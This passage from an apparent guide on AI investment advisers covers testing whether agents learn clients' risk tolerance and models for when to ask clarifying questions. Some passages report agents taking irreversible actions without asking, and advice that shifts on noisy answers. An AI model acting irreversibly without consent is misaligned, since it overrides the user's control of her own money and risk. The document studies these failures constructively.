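The insensitive and overreacting agents have an average error of zero, so their faults show up only when the clients are compared. Current models seem more likely to overreact. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to advise 100 real American households, changing only the household's answer to a 0–10 question about risk. The recommended share in stocks was 48 to 72 percentage points higher for an answer of 10 than for an answer of 0. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any household, whatever its age, wealth or horizon. Under the formula, even a client with a ρ of 50 would hold 2.5% in stocks.

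The developer should also test pairs of clients who have the same risk tolerance but different capacities for loss. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave OpenAI models 1,000 invented clients and the same menu of 20 investments. For most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting the recommendations, and income accounted for very little. Ross and Lo point out that their method works without knowing the correct portfolio, because no reasonable rule would depend almost entirely on one fact about the client. An agent with this fault would give nearly the same advice to a client saving for retirement and a client who needs the money for a house in 18 months, if both stated the same risk tolerance.

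An agent that has learned a client's attitude to risk from her investments should be able to apply it to new decisions, such as whether to buy insurance. Suppose two clients each have $100,000 and face a 5% chance of losing $10,000. Under the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, full cover is worth about $581 to a client with a risk-aversion coefficient (ρ) of 3 and $525 to one with a ρ of 1. If the premium is $550, the agent should buy the policy only for the client with a ρ of 3.

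In *BayesBench* (2026), models could work out a user's type from up to 50 of her ratings, but didn't reliably use this to predict her other ratings accurately. The developer should therefore score the agent's decisions, not its description of the client. With real people, the developer also needs choices from each area being tested, since someone who is cautious with investments may not be cautious about travel. Fish and colleagues similarly found that models' lottery choices didn't predict how risky their advice on real dilemmas was.

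**Larger stakes.** Kim and colleagues' clients want to divide their budget in the same proportions whether it is 100 or 100,000, so an agent that becomes more cautious with the larger budget has added its own attitude to risk. Holt and Laury found that real people often become more cautious as stakes rise. For them, the developer has to collect at least a few choices about large sums, and these choices will usually be hypothetical.

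Bakshi and colleagues used a survey that asked 3,712 households the same four-level question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. In 2009, 41% gave a different answer. When the researchers changed only this answer in the profiles of 800 households, the share of stocks that the models recommended moved by 24 to 35 percentage points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models' randomness explains little of the difference.

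Some movement is right, because a new answer contains some information. Bakshi and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between an answer and what the client's age, wealth and other facts would predict should count:

weight = (reliability − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

Here reliability is the correlation between the two answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain. By this estimate, a change of one level should move the agent's view of the client by a third of a level. The estimate is probably too low, because the financial crisis happened between the two interviews and some people had really changed their minds. Even so, in a separate study with no crisis and only six months between answers, the models' advice moved by 11 to 18 points on average.

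An agent that recommended 50% in stocks to everyone would pass this test perfectly, so the developer must run it together with the test of opposite clients. When Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that answers are noisy, some became steadier, but the recommended stock holding for clients who had said they were unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%. Asking one clarifying question worked better, reducing the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 in a scripted test where the client corrected her answer.

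Repeating questions also lets a developer measure how predictable the client is. He et al.'s records can't be used for this because no market day happens twice, so nobody can say whether 79.82% is close to the best possible score. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which tests models that imitate particular people, uses data from 2,058 Americans who completed the same 17 tasks twice. A developer could do this on a smaller scale by repeating a few questions some weeks later.

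**Client types.** Kim and colleagues recommend testing many combinations of ρ and β and highlighting the worst results. In their experiment, an average would have hidden GPT-5's poor advice to the bold client. Age and wealth also matter. Bakshi and colleagues found that advice was least stable for clients under 40. If the developer tests 27 types, one will look worst by chance alone, so the developer should retest that type with new cases before trying to fix anything.

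The repeat-yesterday rule is one trivial baseline, but the right one depends on the task. For portfolios, it could be a fixed table that converts a client's risk profile into a share in stocks. *ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with a program of this kind, which gave advice from fixed suitability and risk-control rules. The clients were simulated investors of 27 types, and the market data covered Chinese funds from 2021 to 2026. The program scored 64.9 for investment results and risk control, and the best language model scored 64.1. For the accuracy and personal relevance of the advice, the program scored 56 and the best model 81. The difference in results is small and comes from a simulation, but developers still have good reason not to treat well-written, personal advice as proof of a better portfolio.

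A client who sold everything in a panic may not want an agent that would do the same. The developer can show her the agent's decision next to her own and ask which she stands by. The developer should ideally ask before either of them knows how the investment turned out, because a good result may lead her to approve of a decision that was only lucky.

However, users give their approval easily. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 people who used AI advisers seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice, and were more satisfied with an extroverted adviser even though its advice was worse. General descriptions are especially easy to agree with. Wang and colleagues' ten participants rated the accuracy of summaries of their inferred risk preferences at 7.8 out of 9 on average. In He and colleagues' study,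 participants rated a model's explanation of their trading at 3.4 out of 5 for fit with their usual strategy, but only 2.4 for fit with their reasons for the particular decision.

The developer should therefore ask the client about particular decisions, in plain, uniform wording, and mix in some decisions the agent made for a client with the opposite attitude to risk. If she approves of those just as often, her approval is no evidence that the agent has learned her risk tolerance.

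## Mathematical models of when to ask the user

An agent that has a user's answers, trades and instructions will still sometimes be unsure what she would want. It can ask her, which takes her time, or act on its best guess. To choose between the two, it can put a value on the question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give this rule for language-model agents:

net value of a question = expected value of the best decision after the answer − value of the best decision now − cost of asking

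An answer has value only if it could change the agent's decision. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

### The value of one question

Suppose the user with $100,000 can again accept an even chance of ending up with $80,000 or $130,000, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to have a ρ of 1 or 3. Accepting is equivalent to gaining $1,980 if her ρ is 1 and to losing $3,646 if it is 3. The average is a loss of $833, so the agent should decline if it does not ask her.

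An answer that is always correct would let the agent accept when her ρ is 1 and decline when it is 3. The agent would gain $1,980 half the time, so the answer is worth $990. If her answer is right only 80% of the time, the agent accepts correctly in 40% of cases and wrongly in 10%, and the answer is worth 0.4 × $1,980 − 0.1 × $3,646, or about $427. If it is right less than about 65% of the time, the agent should decline whatever she says, so it has no reason to ask.

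The value also depends on what the agent believed beforehand:

| Chance that ρ = 1 | Best choice without asking | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | decline | $99 |
| 50% | decline | $990 |
| 65% | accept, by a small margin | $1,276 |
| 95% | accept | $182 |

If the gamble were a tenth of the size, so that she could lose $2,000 or win $3,000, it would be worth about $407 even to a user with a ρ of 3. The agent should then accept in either case, so asking her is worth nothing, even though the agent is as unsure about her ρ as before. Many agents ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. If that means confidence about her ρ, such an agent would ask about the small gamble, where the answer can't change its decision, but would not ask about the large one at 95% confidence, where a perfect answer is worth $182.

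These figures average certainty equivalents across the two people the user might be. This simplification treats a dollar as equally valuable to both and makes the agent risk neutral about its own mistakes. An agent that instead applied Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² to its uncertainty about the user would value the perfect answer at $495.

Dong and colleagues' rule also accounts for only the next question, which can make an agent give up too early. If the user's answers are right 60% of the time, a single answer is worth nothing, so an agent following the rule would never ask the first question. But three answers with independent errors are together worth about $97 if the agent accepts only when all three point to a ρ of 1.

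### Asking now for the sake of later decisions

The rule sets the cost of a question against a single decision, but an agent can use what it learns about a user's risk attitude for years. The automated adviser that Alsabah and colleagues designed takes this into account. Each month it either asks the investor to choose a portfolio or chooses one itself:

- If it asks, the month's reward is the utility of the portfolio she picks, minus a cost κ.
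- If it doesn't ask, the reward is the utility of the portfolio it picks, with no cost.

They set κ at 0.08% of the investor's savings. This assumes that choosing a portfolio takes her an hour, worth $29.51 at the median American household income, and that she has $37,500 invested.

Calculating the best possible policy is impractical, so the adviser follows a simpler one. In each market state (low, medium or high volatility), it asks until she has made a fixed number of choices, C. After that it invests by itself, using the average risk aversion those choices imply. Alsabah and colleagues prove that C never has to exceed

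1 + 4σ² ÷ (δξ²)

where σ² is the variance of her mistakes, δ is the tolerated chance of settling on the wrong value, and ξ is the gap between neighbouring values of risk aversion. In their simulations, her choices miss her true value by up to 3 points either way and ξ is 0.1. With δ at 5%, the formula then asks for about 24,800 choices in each market state. They used five, and within two years the adviser did almost as well as one that knew her risk aversion from the start.

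Five choices are enough because the formula demands accuracy to the nearest tenth, and that much precision hardly affects the portfolio. After five choices, the estimate is typically off by about 0.8. For an investor whose true value is 5 (on a scale where each point equals two points of ρ), underestimating it by that much costs the equivalent of about $2 a month in a medium-volatility market. Another question costs $29.51, so even one that removed the error would take 15 months to pay for itself.

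The adviser outperformed an investor who chose alone, even when her time was given no value, because it averaged out her mistakes. But it asks a consistent investor as many questions as it asks an erratic one. It also starts a new round of questions in each new market state, so in an investor's first turbulent market it sends her up to five monthly requests to choose a portfolio, perhaps when she is least calm. After five answers in a state, it never asks in that state again, so it would miss a lasting change in her attitude.

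### How often to check for changes

Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, model a client whose risk aversion does change. An adviser who rarely contacts her works from an outdated profile. One who contacts her often gets answers that reflect how the market has just done:

reported risk aversion = actual risk aversion × e^(−βz)

Here z is the average monthly amount by which the market has beaten expectations since the last contact, and β is how strongly z affects her answer. Suppose her actual risk aversion is 3, β is 4, and the market fell 10 percentage points short of expectations last month. With monthly contact, z is −10% and she reports about 4.5. With quarterly contact, if the market met expectations in the previous two months, z is −3.3% and she reports about 3.4.

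Capponi and colleagues measure the resulting error as a personalisation gap, the average relative difference between the risk tolerance the adviser uses and the client's actual one. (In this model, risk tolerance is 1 divided by risk aversion.) The amount in shares is roughly proportional to risk tolerance, so a gap of 12% means that a client who should hold 50% in shares is typically about 6 points too high or too low. Their approximation for the gap is:

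gap ≈ √(2/π) × [(1 − q)a + q√(a² + s²)]

a = βσ ÷ √φ and q = p(φ − 1) ÷ 2

The number of months between contacts is φ. As φ grows, the mood error a shrinks because good and bad months average out, but the chance q that the client's attitude has changed since the last contact rises. The other symbols are the market's monthly volatility σ, the monthly chance p of a change in attitude, and the typical size s of a change.

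With their example values (σ = 5.8%, p = 5%, s = 0.64) and β = 4, the formula gives:

| Contact every | Personalisation gap |
|---|---|
| month | 18.4% |
| 2 months | 14.0% |
| 4 months | 12.4% |
| 6 months | 13.0% |
| 12 months | 18.0% |

The best interval is four months, and monthly contact is about as bad as yearly contact. More generally, monthly contact is too frequent whenever p × s is smaller than β × σ. The best interval is longer when markets are volatile or the client is easily swayed, and shorter when her circumstances change often. Some firms already limit how often clients can change their risk score. Wealthfront, an American automated adviser, allowed one change a month and encouraged people who attempted more than three in a year to try another investment manager.

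The case for infrequent contact depends on two assumptions. One is that the client reacts to the average monthly return since the last contact. If she reacts to the total fall instead, the mood error grows with the time between contacts, and monthly contact is best.

The other is that the adviser takes her answer at face value. It could correct for the market's effect, because it knows what the market has done and can estimate β from the behaviour of similar investors, as Capponi and colleagues explain. An adviser that knew β exactly could divide the 4.5 she reports after the bad month by e^0.4 and recover her actual 3. Monthly contact would then do no harm. Even a rough correction helps. If β is really 4 and the adviser assumes 3, the remaining error is the same as an uncorrected β of 1 would produce, and the best interval falls from four months to two.

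An AI agent can therefore ask its user more often than every four months, correct for recent returns, and change the portfolio only gradually. It should also ask when her circumstances change, as firms must when they learn that a client's profile is out of date.

### Learning from scores

Few people can state their risk aversion as a number. Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, propose an adviser that asks the client to judge investments instead:

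1. The adviser guesses her risk aversion and shows her an investment that suits it, described by its possible gains and losses and their chances.
2. She accepts it, or gives it a score and says whether it is too cautious or too bold.
3. The adviser works out which risk aversion would explain the score, updates its guess and makes another proposal. It stops when a score passes her threshold.

In the model, her score falls steadily as the adviser's guess moves away from her true risk aversion in either direction. If she scored perfectly, a single score and the words "too bold" would identify her risk aversion exactly. Real scores contain errors, so Wang and Wong compare updating the guess from her latest score alone with averaging the values implied by all her scores.

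Suppose her true value is 5, she accepts any proposal based on a guess between 4.5 and 5.5, and her scores imply values that miss by up to 1 point either way, all equally likely. An adviser that uses only the latest score has a 50% chance of success with each new guess, so it needs two on average. For the adviser that averages, Wang and Wong prove that the chance of an acceptable Nth guess is at least

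1 − [σ² ÷ (N − 1)] × [1 ÷ (distance to lower limit)² + 1 ÷ (distance to upper limit)²]

where σ² is the variance of the errors. For the tenth guess this guarantees 70%, and the actual chance in this example is about 99%.

Averaging makes the proposals steadier but doesn't always finish sooner. Wang and Wong present two pairs of simulated conversations in which emotional shocks often disturb the client's scores. With a threshold of 92%, averaging takes four tries to reach an acceptable proposal in one pair, while the other method takes six. In the second pair, averaging takes five tries and the other method takes three.

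Once the client accepts a proposal, the adviser knows a range that probably contains her risk aversion. It can then adapt the portfolio to new market forecasts without asking her again.

Wang and Wong argue that judging one proposal at a time is easier than comparing a whole menu. But the adviser stops at the first acceptable proposal, which may not be the best one. If a client would accept any proposal based on a ρ from 4 to 6, her allocation depends only on the adviser's starting guess. Under the earlier formula, starting at 4 puts 31% of her money in shares, while starting at 6 puts in 21%. This matters because people readily approve plausible advice, as they did in the tests with AI advisers. The adviser could reduce the problem by following each acceptance with a proposal from the other side of the range and asking which she prefers. Wang and Wong tested the mechanism only on simulated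 clients, so nobody yet knows how well people's scores would fit the model.

### Language models that clarify or act

An AI agent built on a language model has no formula for its user's likely answers. Dong and colleagues have the model estimate everything the rule requires:

1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It proposes several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.
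3. For each question, it predicts how each possible user would answer and how the answer would change its probabilities.
4. It calculates the net value of each question, then asks the best one or acts.

The method was tested with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and flight selection. In the flight task, the agent saw which flights a user had chosen from five earlier sets and had to predict which of three new ones she would prefer. Across tasks and penalties for asking questions, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

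The model's main weakness is that its probabilities may be wrong. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the user's ρ is 1 when the evidence supports only 50%. It would value a perfect answer about the $100,000 at $182. The answer is really worth $1,823, because half the time it would prevent a $3,646 mistake.

Simply telling a model to ask when unsure doesn't work well either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They therefore train models with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking a useful question. Another trained agent, described in *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Its decisions about whether to ask were right 83.95% of the time across vague and complete instructions, while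 other methods that asked about as often could be much less accurate. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test with 48 incomplete tasks, the same change to the software around the model could help one model and hurt another.

Most of these tests involve missing facts, such as a shirt size or a file name, which a user can supply exactly. But her answer about risk may be wrong, and in the gamble above it is useful only if it is right at least 65% of the time. A developer who reuses a clarification method from shopping or coding should therefore reduce the value that the method assigns to questions about risk.

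### What questions cost the user

The cost of asking is the hardest part of the rule to measure. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, give each question a cost of one unit, plus up to one unit for being hard to read and up to one for being avoidable. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. They tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with another model playing the user, and limited how many questions an agent could ask:

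| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is the better guide because agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. An agent limited to one question misses half of the reward that asking questions could have added.

Models differed widely in how effectively they asked questions. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%.

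Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of Dong and colleagues' method, and it didn't lower the attention cost. This is weak evidence against the original rule, because the version they tested measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty. As the small gamble above shows, an answer can remove all the uncertainty about a user's ρ without improving the decision.

To check the attention cost measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, they found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidable questions explained most of this, while question length made little difference. An agent should therefore keep a record of what the user has said about risk and check it before asking. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents such a memory, attention cost fell by a further 13%. But in the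 shopping tasks, the agents sometimes mistook options on a product page for the user's preferences. An investment agent could make the same mistake with a portfolio that a broker had preselected.

This is still weak evidence about fatigue, because the annotators were reading transcripts and simulated users don't get tired. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that real users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them.

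An agent can learn little from a routine approval. Suppose half of all users should accept the $100,000 gamble and half should decline, but 93% click "approve". Then at least 86% of those who should decline have approved it. An agent that acted on the approvals would leave its users worse off than one that declined for everybody, by the equivalent of $578 each on average. For a decision like this, the agent should ask the user to choose between two described outcomes, because she can't answer that question with a reflexive yes.

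### Irreversible decisions

If an agent can undo a decision cheaply, it can act first and let the user object. For the agent that is 95% sure the user's ρ is 1, a perfect answer is worth $182 if it can't undo the gamble. If it could cancel for $100 as soon as she objected, asking first would save $100 in 5% of cases, or $5 on average, which may not be worth her attention.

Agents don't reliably make this distinction by themselves. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 69 kinds of task with instructions of varying clarity. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread and couldn't be undone. They asked much more often when they couldn't tell which file or server the user meant. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing name gives an agent something specific to ask about, whereas danger alone doesn't. By the same logic, an investment agent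 might ask which account to use, then put the house money into shares without checking that the user wants to take that risk. The tests used small models, and larger ones may do better. A developer can avoid relying on the model's judgement by requiring the agent to ask before any large purchase that the user can't reverse.

The question also has to come early. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information to agents at different points in long tasks. They expected its value to fall as the agent commits itself:

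value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions already committed)

On one set of tasks, agents that learned the user's goal 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. That rate fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and to 39% when they learned it 70% of the way through, about the same as the 40% for agents that never learned it. When models could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

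Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint of a task is worse than none. Their results don't fully support this, because on coding tasks, learning about a constraint 90% of the way through raised success from 56% to 68%. A late question about risk can also be useful if the agent has money left to invest or can sell what it bought. But if the agent is buying a property fund that locks up the user's savings for five years, it has to ask before the first payment.

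### Stakes outside past experience

An agent's estimate of its user's ρ is least reliable for sums much larger than any it has seen her handle. Suppose her choices over a few hundred dollars suggest a ρ of 1.2, give or take 0.3. The gamble over $80,000 and $130,000 is worth taking if her ρ is below 1.67, so the agent would estimate only a 6% chance that she should decline it. But people often become more cautious as stakes rise. If her ρ for large sums could easily differ by a point from her ρ for small ones, the chance that she should decline rises to about a third.

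More observations of small choices would reduce the 0.3 but not the extra point. The agent could simply ask whenever the possible loss is larger than any the user has knowingly risked. The question should state that loss in dollars.

### Conflicts between words and behaviour

A question is more valuable when what a user says conflicts with what she does, because the conflict moves the agent's beliefs towards the middle of the range. If her choices suggest a ρ of 1, her instruction suggests 3, and the agent gives the choices a 57% chance of being right, as in Ellis and Huang's experiment, a perfect answer about the $100,000 is worth about $1,129. Alsabah and colleagues note that Singapore's financial regulator proposed in 2017 that automated advisers resolve inconsistent answers by asking more questions or contacting the client.

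Asking the same general question again is unlikely to settle the conflict, since the user has already answered it one way in words and another way through her actions. The agent should show her both answers together. For example, it could tell her that she asked for steady long-term growth but has moved a third of her shares into cash, and ask whether it should go by her stated goal or by the sale.

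Timing matters most after a market fall. Capponi and colleagues note that when market events trigger contact with a client, it tends to come after extreme returns, when her answers are most distorted. They suggest showing her the long-run effect of selling. In their ten-year simulation, a client who kept 60% in shares throughout gained 88% on average, while one who cut this to 42% in every recession gained 74%. The simulation assumes that shares earn more during recessions than at other times, so the agent shouldn't present the difference as a promise.

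If the user still wants to sell after seeing the figures, the agent should sell. It can leave her long-term profile unchanged until it asks her again a few months later, when recent returns influence her answer less.
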